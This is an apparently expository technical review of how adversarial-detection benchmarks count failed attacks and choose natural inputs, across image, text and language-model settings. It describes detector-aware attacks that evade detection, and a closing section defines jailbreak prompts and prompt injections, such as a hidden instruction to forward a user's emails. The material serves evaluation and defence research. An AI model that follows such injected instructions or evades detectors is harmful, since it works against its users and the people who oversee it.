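The additional images in the combined test raise the AUROC because they are easier for the detector. Granese and colleagues attribute the effect to the larger number of true positives, but AUROC doesn't depend on how many adversarial inputs there are. To measure how much harder the combined test is than a single attack, a tester would have to compute both scores on the images where that attack succeeds.

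The strict rule also makes the score depend on how many attacks succeed on each image. Under an L∞ budget of 0.03125, an average of 8.28 out of 12 attacks fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier. If a detector had an independent 95% chance of catching each successful attack, it would get credit for 95% of images with one success but only 66% of images with eight. Detections on the same image are unlikely to be independent, so the real difference would probably be smaller. But a detector still has fewer chances to fail when its classifier resists more attacks, so it can score higher without being better at recognizing any of the attacks.

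## Scores that count every attack

A tester can avoid labeling failed attacks by keeping every attack attempt in the denominator and recording a loss only when the perturbed input fools the classifier and the detector accepts it.

### Joint success rate and undetected rate

Malinin and Gales proposed a score of this kind in 2018, the joint success rate, which is the share of attacks that both fool the classifier and evade the detector. Earlier papers had measured attack success and detection separately, although a real attacker needs to do both. Malinin and Gales also object that an ordinary ROC curve does not count failed attacks in a system's favor. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fooling inputs on each of two classifiers, and an attack fools the first classifier on 90% of attempts and the second on 10%. The filtered detection rate is 80% for both, but the joint success rates are 18%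 and 2%.

Malinin and Gales call an input "positive" when the detector accepts it as natural. Their true-positive rate is the share of natural inputs the detector accepts, and their false positives are attacks it accepts. The joint success rate is their false-positive rate with failed attacks counted as zero.

Qin and colleagues defined the undetected rate a year later, in one version for untargeted attacks and one for targeted attacks:

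R_u = share of attempts where f(x′) ≠ y and the detector accepts x′

R_t = share of attempts where f(x′) = t and the detector accepts x′

Here f is the classifier, y the true label and t the attacker's target class. R_t leaves out accepted errors assigned to a class other than t, such as a cat labelled "dog" when the attacker wanted "ship".

The untargeted rate follows from the quantities used so far, because the detector accepts a share 1 − D_f of the fooling inputs:

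undetected rate = s·(1 − D_f)

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports the same product, the attack success rate times the detector's false-negative rate, and describes the success rate as only a scaling factor. This is true for one fixed attack on one classifier, because the success rate s is then the same for every detector, and the undetected rate gives the same ranking of detectors as the filtered detection rate.

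Detector A from the earlier example missed 45 of the 450 fooling inputs, so its undetected rate over 1,000 attempts is 4.5%. Detector B missed 180, so its rate is 18%. The formula doesn't include D_n, so flagging more of the failed attacks doesn't improve B's score, although it put B ahead when failures counted as adversarial.

Keeping every attempt in the denominator also avoids some oddities of filtered scores. If an attack never fools the classifier, the filtered detection rate is undefined (zero divided by zero), while the undetected rate is zero. Unaltered copies of correctly classified images don't count against the defense, because they don't fool the classifier.

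Counting every attack also makes it easier to combine several attacks on the same image. A tester can count an image as lost if at least one attack on it fools the classifier and passes the detector. At a given threshold, the share of images lost to the group of attacks can't be lower than the share lost to any single attack, since every image lost to one attack is also lost to the group. In contrast, the filtered AUROCs that Granese and colleagues reported sometimes improved when they added attacks.

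### Setting the threshold

A detector that flags everything has an undetected rate of zero, so the undetected rate should be reported with the false-positive rate. Qin and colleagues plot the undetected rate against the false-positive rate. The curve starts at s, where the detector flags nothing, and falls to zero, where it flags everything. The area under the curve is s·(1 − AUROC_f), and smaller is better. With s = 0.45 and the AUROCs assumed earlier on fooling inputs (0.95 for A and 0.80 for B), the area is 0.0225 for A and 0.09 for B.

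Malinin and Gales instead report the joint success rate at the equal-error point, the threshold where that rate equals the false-positive rate (the share of natural inputs that the detector flags). This makes systems harder to compare, because each is judged at its own false-positive rate. Detector A's equal-error point lies between 4.5% and 5%, and detector B's lies between 5% and 18%. B's joint success rate would be lower at its equal-error point than at a 5% false-positive rate, but only because B would flag more natural inputs.

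The equal-error convention also produces some unusable thresholds. In Malinin and Gales's CIFAR-10 tests, two iterative attacks had joint success rates above 90% against an ordinary network, so by definition the detector was also flagging more than 90% of natural images. They note that a rate above 50% means the detector would do better with its rule reversed. Their best prior network let through at most 15% of the same attacks while flagging the same share of natural images, so this result isn't comparable with an undetected rate measured with 5% of natural images flagged. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) keeps both the measure and the convention.

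### Which attempts and which errors count

Definitions of "every attack" differ in how they treat images the classifier got wrong before the attack. Qin and colleagues' untargeted rate counts any wrong answer the detector accepts, including errors the attack didn't cause. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) counts a loss only if the classifier was right on the natural image, but divides by all images. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) excludes the initial errors from both the losses and the total.

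In the earlier example, the classifier misclassified 70 of the 1,000 natural images, and 390 of the 450 fooling inputs were new errors. The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of the new errors and 90% of the other 60 fooling inputs.

| Definition | Losses | Attempts counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any accepted wrong answer | 45 | 1,000 | 4.5% |
| New errors only, all images | 39 | 1,000 | 3.9% |
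| New errors only, correct starts | 39 | 930 | 4.2% |

The differences grow with the classifier's natural error rate. If a classifier gets 35% of natural images wrong and the detector flags 5% of images whether or not the classifier is right, the first definition gives an undetected rate of about 33% before any attack.

The success criterion still matters, because the score counts every fooling input that the detector accepts as a mistake. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, asked people to label house-number images that had fooled the classifier and passed the detector. People chose the attacker's target class 69.7% of the time for attacks made without access to the classifier's parameters, compared with 14.3% for attacks on an ordinary network. In the first case, the classifier agreed with people on most of the images counted as mistakes, so the undetected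 rate exaggerated the harm.

A missing perturbation budget can have a similar effect. In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) found that DDN, an attack that searches for small L2 changes, beat their defence on 94.1% of MNIST images. But the L2 size of its perturbations rose from 0.787 against the unprotected classifier to 10.252 against the defended one, more than the budget of 8.9 that Tramèr had criticized as large enough to turn one digit into another. Li and colleagues reasonably doubt that such images are real successes, though fixing a limit before the test would have been a better way to exclude them.

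### System scores and detector scores

The undetected rate measures the classifier and detector as one system, so a good number can come from either part.

| System | Attack success rate | Detection rate on fooling inputs | Undetected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier, no detector | 10% | none | 10% |
| Weak classifier, good detector | 90% | 90% | 9% |

The two systems are almost equally safe against this attack, but a reader couldn't tell from the rate alone that the first has no detector. The second has one, which also rejects some natural inputs.

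In a real case, Qin and colleagues attached the same kind of detector to a capsule network and to a conventional convolutional network. The detector reconstructs the input from what the network has encoded about the predicted class, and flags the input if the reconstruction matches it poorly. The table gives their results for a targeted attack that takes the detector into account. The last column is calculated as 1 − undetected rate / success rate, assuming that both published figures come from the same attack run.

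| Dataset and network | Attack success rate | Undetected rate | Fooling inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, capsule | 50.7% | 33.7% | 34% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.6% | 68.1% | 31% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), capsule | 53.7% | 29.8% | 45% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 89.8% | 84.4% | 6% |
| SVHN, capsule | 82.0% | 79.2% | 3% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1% |

On MNIST, the capsule system's undetected rate is half that of the convolutional one, but the two detectors catch almost the same share of fooling inputs, so nearly all of the advantage comes from a classifier that is harder to fool. On SVHN, the capsule system leads by 19 points even though neither detector catches much. Fashion-MNIST is the only dataset where better detection explains a large part of the gap. Qin and colleagues conclude that the capsule network detected adversarial examples more accurately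 on every dataset. The undetected rates support a claim about the systems, but for this attack on MNIST and SVHN they provide little information about detection.

The comparison in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* has the same problem. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false-positive rate, the proposed system's undetected rate was 28.9% against an attack aware of its detector, while two rival detectors had rates of about 98% against attacks aware of theirs. The attack fooled the proposed system's classifier on only 46.8% of attempts, so the detector caught about 38% of the inputs that fooled the classifier. If the attack had always fooled the classifier and the detector had still caught 38%, the undetected rate would have been about 62%. That is still much better than 98%, but the classifier's robustness accounts for roughly half of the published lead.

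Li and colleagues publish each attack's success rate with and without the detector, which makes it easier to see how much of the protection comes from the classifier and how much from the detector. On MNIST, an FGSM attack succeeded on 27.1% of images without the detector and on none with it. The success rate of an attack by Carlini and Wagner fell from 100% to 0.8%. Both final rates are close to zero, but the detector made a much larger difference in the second case. Their cut-off for a successful defence is lenient, though. They consider an attack defeated if it succeeds on less than half of the images, so a targeted attack that succeeded on 48.5% of their ImageNet images counts as defeated.

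Some papers reverse the system score and report the share of attempts that do no harm. *A Few Large Shifts* defines robust accuracy as one minus the joint success rate, so an attempt counts as harmless if the classifier answers correctly or the detector catches its wrong answer. In one set of tests at a 5% false-positive rate, robust accuracy was 21% to 23% for the detector alone and about 93% when the defence included a further component. The increase could come from fewer inputs fooling the classifier, more detections or both, and robust accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

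A score for the whole system can also have this labelling problem. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an end-to-end accuracy, defined as the share of inputs that are either natural, correctly classified and accepted, or adversarial and correctly blocked. If the adversarial set includes failed attacks, accepting one counts as an error even though the user gets a right answer. Suppose the classifier is right on all 1,000 natural images in the example of A and B. A then scores 81.5% (950 natural images accepted plus 680 perturbed ones blocked, out of 2,000) and B scores 83.0%. If accepted failed attacks count as correct, A scores 95.3% and B scores 88.5%.

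Some papers still score the detector alone. *NeuroTrace* (2026) lists accuracy, precision, recall and F1-score (which combines precision and recall), along with the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate and the false-positive rate at 95% detection. Converting a detection rate into an undetected rate requires the attack success rate, and works only if the detection rate counts only inputs that fool the classifier.

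An operator deciding whether to deploy a classifier with a detector needs to know the undetected rate, which is the share of attacks that produce a wrong answer the system accepts, and how many ordinary inputs the system will refuse. A researcher comparing a new detection method with an old one on an existing classifier needs the filtered detection rate. That rate isolates the detector's performance only when both methods protect the same classifier.

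### Attacks that ignore the detector

Many perturbed versions of the same image may fool a classifier. An attack that ignores the detector returns one of them, whether or not the detector would flag it. If the detector does flag it, the test counts this as a success for the defence, even if another version within the same budget would have fooled the classifier and gone undetected. *Learning to Separate Clusters* therefore defines a loss by whether any version within the budget would do both. A test with a single attack can find only some of these versions, so its undetected rate tends to be too low.

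The filtered detection rate is too optimistic for the same reason. Filtering ensures that the remaining inputs fool the classifier, but the attack that produced them may not have been designed to evade the detector. The two rival detectors in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* had undetected rates of 0.1% and 0.0% against a standard attack, but 97.8% and 98.4% against detector-aware attacks. Nearly all of these attacks fooled the classifier, so the detection rate was roughly one minus the undetected rate and must have fallen from nearly 100% to about 2%.

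Li and colleagues found a similar collapse on CIFAR-10. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.99 against a targeted DDN attack that wasn't designed to evade it, but the attack succeeded on every image once it was adapted to the detector. They conclude that AUROC is "no longer suitable" for measuring the worst case. The choice of attack probably matters more here than the choice of score, since the undetected rate under the original attack would have looked just as reassuring.

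*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* examines three detection defences and finds that the original evaluation of one had attacked only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced its robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%. To spot such evaluations, the paper proposes modifying the classifier so that every test image has at least one perturbed version known to fool it and pass the detector, then checking how often the attack finds one. The original attack succeeded on 26% of images and the stronger one on 99%. Carlini argues in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that withstanding earlier attacks is necessary but not sufficient, because an evaluation has to try to defeat the specific defence.

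How often an attack fools the classifier, or evades the detector, is a poor measure of its strength when taken alone. A standard targeted attack fooled Qin and colleagues' capsule network on 86% of MNIST images, but the share of attempts that also escaped detection rounded to zero. A detector-aware attack fooled the network on only 50.7%, yet 33.7% of all attempts both fooled it and escaped detection. Ranking the two attacks by how often they fooled the network would therefore put the weaker one first. Evading the detector is even less informative by itself, because an unaltered photograph does so 95% of the time when the false-positive rate is 5%.

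The two parts of the undetected rate must therefore come from the same perturbed inputs. Multiplying the standard attack's 86% success rate by the 66% of fooling inputs that the detector missed under the other attack would give an undetected rate of about 57%, which neither attack achieved.

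## Filtering rules in image, text and language-model benchmarks

Readers need to know the attack success rate and which natural inputs the benchmark used to interpret a filtered detection rate. The image and text benchmarks discussed here mostly discard failed attacks, but they choose their natural inputs differently, and that choice can affect the results as much as the filtering does.

### Successful attacks on images

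Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight image detectors. Like Granese and colleagues in *MEAD*, they tested only on successful attacks. They list detection and false-positive rates in separate columns and the classifier's accuracy under each attack in another table, so readers can estimate the undetected rate.

On MNIST, a high-confidence version of the Carlini–Wagner attack with a budget of 80/255 left 43.36% of images correctly classified, so it fooled the classifier on about 57%. A detector based on image statistics flagged 58.62% of the images that fooled the classifier, so about 23% of all images fooled the classifier and escaped detection. At a budget of 128/255, the attack fooled the classifier on about 91% of images and the detector flagged 5.9% of those, so about 86% of all images fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

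The natural images seem to be the same for every attack. Feature squeezing has the same false-positive rate on MNIST, 5.27%, for each of the 19 white-box attacks (those made with full access to the classifier), which would be very unlikely if the natural set depended on which images each attack succeeded on. The originals of failed attacks therefore apparently stay in the natural set while their altered versions leave the adversarial set. In the earlier example, the same imbalance allowed a detector that only recognized difficult images to score well above chance.

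### Two ways to build a text benchmark

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) write in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that researchers have rarely discussed in detail how to build a detection test set. They ran four attacks on four classifiers and four text datasets, then released the results so that others wouldn't have to rerun the attacks, one of which took up to 44 hours to produce 5,000 examples.

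All four attacks replace words. TextFooler chooses replacements whose word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how words are used) are similar to those of the original words, PWWS takes them from the WordNet dictionary, and BAE uses a language model to generate them. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with tighter limits on how much the meaning may change.

Yoo and colleagues attack only texts that the classifier labels correctly and discard the failed attacks in their main tests. They describe two ways to choose the natural texts:

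- Scenario 1 uses two separate groups of texts. The successful attacks on the first group form the adversarial set, and the second group forms the natural set.
- Scenario 2 uses a single group. The successful attacks on it form the adversarial set, and the whole group also serves as the natural set.

In both scenarios, the natural set can include texts that the classifier gets wrong, although no attack starts from such a text. The tester can choose the ratio of adversarial to natural texts in Scenario 1, but in Scenario 2 it equals the classifier's accuracy multiplied by the attack success rate.

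The ratio affects the F1-score through precision, the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial. For every natural text in Scenario 2, there are r adversarial ones, so:

F1 = 2·r·D_f / (r·D_f + r + false-positive rate)

The table gives results for Yoo and colleagues' own detector on BERT, a language model trained here to sort AG-News headlines and articles by topic. They set every threshold to flag 10% of natural texts.

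| Attack | Success rate | F1, Scenario 1 | F1, Scenario 2 | AUROC, Scenario 1 | AUROC, Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 81% | 93.2% | 91.9% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| PWWS | 57% | 89.3% | 86.2% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| BAE | 14% | 93.7% | 69.9% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| TF-adj | 5% | 95.4% | 47.4% | 97.5% | 96.6% |

TF-adj has the highest F1-score in Scenario 1 and by far the lowest in Scenario 2, yet the detector recognizes it almost equally well in both. BERT's accuracy on AG-News was 94.2%, so r is about 0.047 for this attack. With the reported detection rate of 96.6%, the formula gives an F1-score of 47%, which matches the published figure. The failed attacks are no longer in the test, but their number still largely determines the F1-score, though not the AUROC.

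Filtering can also remove an entire attack from a benchmark. On SST-2, a collection of short movie reviews, TF-adj produced only about 80 successes from 1,700 texts, so Yoo and colleagues left out that combination. In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) extended the benchmark to nine attacks and called it STAKEOUT. They followed Scenario 1 and published success rates, but dropped some candidate attacks for rarely fooling the classifiers. A detector's average score on STAKEOUT is therefore limited evidence of how it handles weak attacks.

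### Returning the failed attacks to the test

Yoo and colleagues also ran a preliminary test that included failed attacks and labelled them adversarial, and they suggest a reason for doing so. If a company uses a classifier to measure what customers think of a film, it should discard a review written by an attacker even if the classifier classifies it correctly, because the review doesn't represent a customer's opinion. This reason doesn't depend on preventing wrong answers or warning an operator.

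Including failed attacks changed AUROC little for TextFooler and PWWS but sharply reduced it for BAE and TF-adj. Yoo and colleagues say this is because TextFooler and PWWS succeed almost every time. That is roughly true for BERT on the movie-review datasets IMDB and SST-2, where their success rates were 87% to 99%. On AG-News, however, PWWS succeeded only 57% of the time, so the explanation doesn't fit all of the data.

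Including failed attempts could greatly reduce the AUROC for TF-adj. On IMDB, this attack fooled BERT on 11% of attempts, and the detector's AUROC on the successes was 98.7%. If the failed attempts were indistinguishable from natural reviews, including them would reduce the AUROC to 0.11 × 98.7% + 0.89 × 50%, or about 55%. Yoo and colleagues note that some failed attempts are identical or nearly identical to the original text, and therefore warn that a low detection rate in this test doesn't necessarily mean that the attack is clever.

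### Natural texts and their altered versions

Scenario 2 puts the original and altered versions of a text in the same test. This may matter little for a detector with a fixed rule, and the AUROCs in the two scenarios are nearly the same. The risk is greater for a detector trained on some of the texts. If the training data includes a review and the test data includes its altered version, the detector may recognize the review instead of the tampering.

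*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by keeping each original text and all its altered versions together in the training, validation or test data. The benchmark contains 909,987 natural texts and 1,504,607 successful attacks, which came from running twelve attacks against three classifiers on six collections of text.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, go further and keep the two versions of a text out of the same evaluation altogether. They build their test from the data that Yoo and colleagues released:

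1. They keep the attacks that fooled the classifier.
2. They split these successes into two equal groups.
3. They use the altered texts from the first group as the adversarial set.
4. They use the originals of the second group as the natural set.
5. If the natural set is too small, they add the originals of failed attacks.

No text appears in both versions, but the two sets contain the same kind of text, because an attack succeeded on every text in the first four steps. This controls for how easy a text is to attack, without the near-duplicates of Scenario 2.

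The results suggest that this control matters. Chiang and Lee's detector flags a text if the classifier has low confidence in its answer. The table compares it, for BERT on IMDB, with Yoo and colleagues' detector, which flags a text if the classifier's internal representation of it is unusual for the predicted class.

| Attack | Success rate | AUROC, Chiang and Lee | AUROC, Yoo and colleagues, Scenario 1 |
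|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99% | 0.98 | 0.977 |
| PWWS | 97% | 0.98 | 0.952 |
| BAE | 64% | 0.97 | 0.969 |
| TF-adj | 11% | 0.82 | 0.987 |

TF-adj is the easiest attack to detect in one study and the hardest in the other, probably because it succeeds only on the most vulnerable reviews and Chiang and Lee take their natural reviews from the same group. The classifier was probably unsure about many of these reviews before the attack, so low confidence is a poor sign of tampering. TextFooler succeeds on nearly every review, so selecting natural reviews the same way gives an almost ordinary sample.

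The studies also use different detectors, which may account for some of the gap. Chiang and Lee attribute some of their weak TF-adj results to small samples, but that can't explain this result because the adversarial set had the full 500 reviews. Running the confidence detector on randomly chosen natural reviews would show how much the matching affects the result.

Chiang and Lee say they use the same setting as Yoo and colleagues, and call their own detector simpler but equally powerful. That comparison is unreliable because the two papers use different natural sets. Chiang and Lee's set contains only texts that the classifier labelled correctly, which probably helps a detector that looks for low confidence. They also draw those texts from the ones that attacks succeeded on, which probably hurts such a detector. The published AUROCs don't separate the two effects.

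Splitting the successes also halves the adversarial set, so the 80 successful TF-adj attacks on SST-2 become 40, too few for a precise estimate. Step 5 then weakens the matching where attacks succeed least often, because it fills the natural set with texts on which the attack failed.

The random choice of natural texts can affect the result. Colombo and colleagues repeated their tests with ten random seeds, which changed the natural texts. On IMDB, the false-positive rate at 90% detection varied by more than 30 percentage points between seeds for two of the attacks. A difference of a few points between two detectors would therefore mean little unless both were tested on the same natural texts.

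### Toxic comments as a shortcut

TCAB's natural set has a further problem in its three collections of online comments, where the classifiers detect abuse. Asthana and colleagues attack only toxic comments, reasonably assuming that an attacker wants to get abuse past a filter, but they draw the natural comments at random from the test set. Only about 8% of the Civil Comments collection is toxic.

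A detector could exploit this difference without detecting any tampering. Asthana and colleagues asked people to rate altered comments from Civil Comments, and the raters still considered 81.3% toxic. A rule that flagged every toxic comment would therefore catch about 81% of the attacks and flag roughly 8% of the natural comments. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, would be about 87%. The best detector Asthana and colleagues tested reached 90.5% for attacks on RoBERTa, another language model.

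That comparison is rough, because the human ratings and the dataset's own labels may differ. It also does not prove that the detector took the shortcut. In Hatebase, a collection of tweets, 83.2% of the texts are toxic, so flagging toxicity would be no better than chance, yet the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 93.3%. Still, the Civil Comments result would be stronger evidence that the detector recognizes attacks if the natural set contained only toxic comments that the classifier had labelled correctly.

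Asthana and colleagues built TCAB to help identify which attack produced a text, partly to uncover the people behind abuse campaigns. Failed attempts would be useful evidence for this, but the benchmark includes only successful ones. The attacks succeeded in 61% to 66% of attempts, depending on the classifier, so roughly 775,000 to 960,000 failures must have been left out.

*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) similarly trains and tests its detector on 2,000 successful attacks per class and an equal number of natural texts. One part of the test is harder because the detector's training data excludes the attack used for evaluation.

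### When a word substitution changes the right answer

Colombo and colleagues point out that replacing one word can change the meaning of a sentence, unlike making a tiny change to a photograph. In an example from TCAB, an attack changes "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier's answer changes from negative to positive. The benchmark records this as a successful attack, even though "positive" is the correct label for the new sentence.

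Even if a benchmark attacks only texts that the classifier labels correctly, the perturbation can change a text's true label. The classifier may then be right to change its prediction, but a filter that keeps every text whose prediction changed would still count the attack as successful. Diochnos and colleagues' error-region definition would exclude such cases, because it requires the classifier to be wrong about the perturbed text.

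Asthana and colleagues estimated how often altered texts that fooled a classifier kept their true label. They showed each of 5,581 such texts to five raters and took the median rating. The original label still applied to about 81% of the texts from each abuse dataset, but to only 48% to 52% of those from the three sentiment datasets. About half of the successful attacks on sentiment classifiers may therefore not have caused a clear mistake.

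The true share could be lower. The raters judged the altered texts, so some raters may have disagreed with the dataset's labels for the original texts too. Positive and negative texts also counted as having lost their label if their median rating was neutral, although calling a neutral sentence positive is arguably still an error.

Filtering tends to raise the share of inputs whose meaning the attack has changed, because an accurate classifier should change its answer when the meaning changes. Suppose an attack alters 1,000 reviews and reverses the meaning of 100 of them. The classifier correctly changes its answer on 90 of those 100, and the attack fools it on 90 of the other 900. Filtering keeps the 180 reviews on which the answer changed. Half of these have a reversed meaning, compared with 10% of all the altered reviews. The benchmark also discards the other 10 reversed reviews as failed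 attacks, although the classifier's unchanged answers are now wrong.

Loose limits on a text attack may cause a benchmark to count correct answers as errors. Stricter limits can reduce this problem, but they make many more attacks fail. TextFooler requires a similarity score of at least 0.84 between the original and altered text, while TF-adj requires 0.98 and also sets a stricter limit for individual words. On BERT, the tighter limits cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 11% on IMDB and from 96% to 5% on SST-2. Benchmark designers who use such strict limits have to decide what to do with the failed attacks, which are the large majority.

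### Jailbreak prompts and prompt injections

Researchers who build benchmarks for detecting attacks on large language models must also decide whether to discard failed attempts. A jailbreak prompt is a message written to make a chatbot provide something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. Either kind of attack fails if the model refuses or ignores it.

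Failed attacks on language models differ from failed attacks on images. An altered photograph that the classifier still labels correctly may be harmless, but a disguised request for help with a crime shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses it. So does a hidden instruction to forward a user's emails to a stranger. It would be odd to label either one natural just because the attack failed.

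Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the model and can change when the model is updated. Suppose 300 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts work on one model, 60 work on another, and 40 work on both. If the benchmark labels failed prompts as natural, 280 prompts have opposite labels for the two models. If it discards them instead, the two models' test sets share only 40 prompts. A label based on the prompt's intent would be the same for both models.

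Filtering is still useful here because a collection may contain many crude prompts that are easy to detect and that every current model refuses. Including them could hide a detector's weakness on the few prompts that work. If testers record each model's response to each prompt, they can measure detection with and without filtering.

Attack success is harder to judge for language models than for image classifiers, because there is no single correct label to compare the response with. A model may refuse part of a request, or comply but give useless instructions. Two benchmarks could judge the same response differently, so one might keep an attack that the other discards.

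The natural set for a jailbreak benchmark needs to be chosen as carefully as the one in TCAB. Many jailbreak prompts have no harmless original, so the comparison texts must come from other sources. If those texts are mostly cooking questions and travel plans, a detector may learn to recognize dangerous topics instead of attacks. Including ordinary questions about crime, medicine or computer security would test whether the detector can tell an attack from a legitimate request on the same subject.

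### Published rules compared

| Benchmark | Date | Failed attacks | Natural inputs | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldahdooh and colleagues (images) | 2021 | Left out | Apparently the same images for every attack | Yes, as classifier accuracy under attack |
| Granese and colleagues, *MEAD* (images) | 2022 | Left out | Every natural image in the test set | Yes |
| Yoo and colleagues, main tests (text) | 2022 | Left out | A separate group of texts, or the group that was attacked | Yes |
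| Yoo and colleagues, preliminary test (text) | 2022 | Labelled adversarial | Normal texts | Yes |
| Chiang and Lee (text) | 2022 | Left out, but their originals may join the natural set | Originals of other successful attacks | No, but Yoo and colleagues report it for the same data |
| Asthana and colleagues, TCAB (text) | 2022 | Left out | Random texts from the test set | Yes |
| Colombo and colleagues, STAKEOUT (text) | 2023 | Left out | A separate group of texts | Yes |
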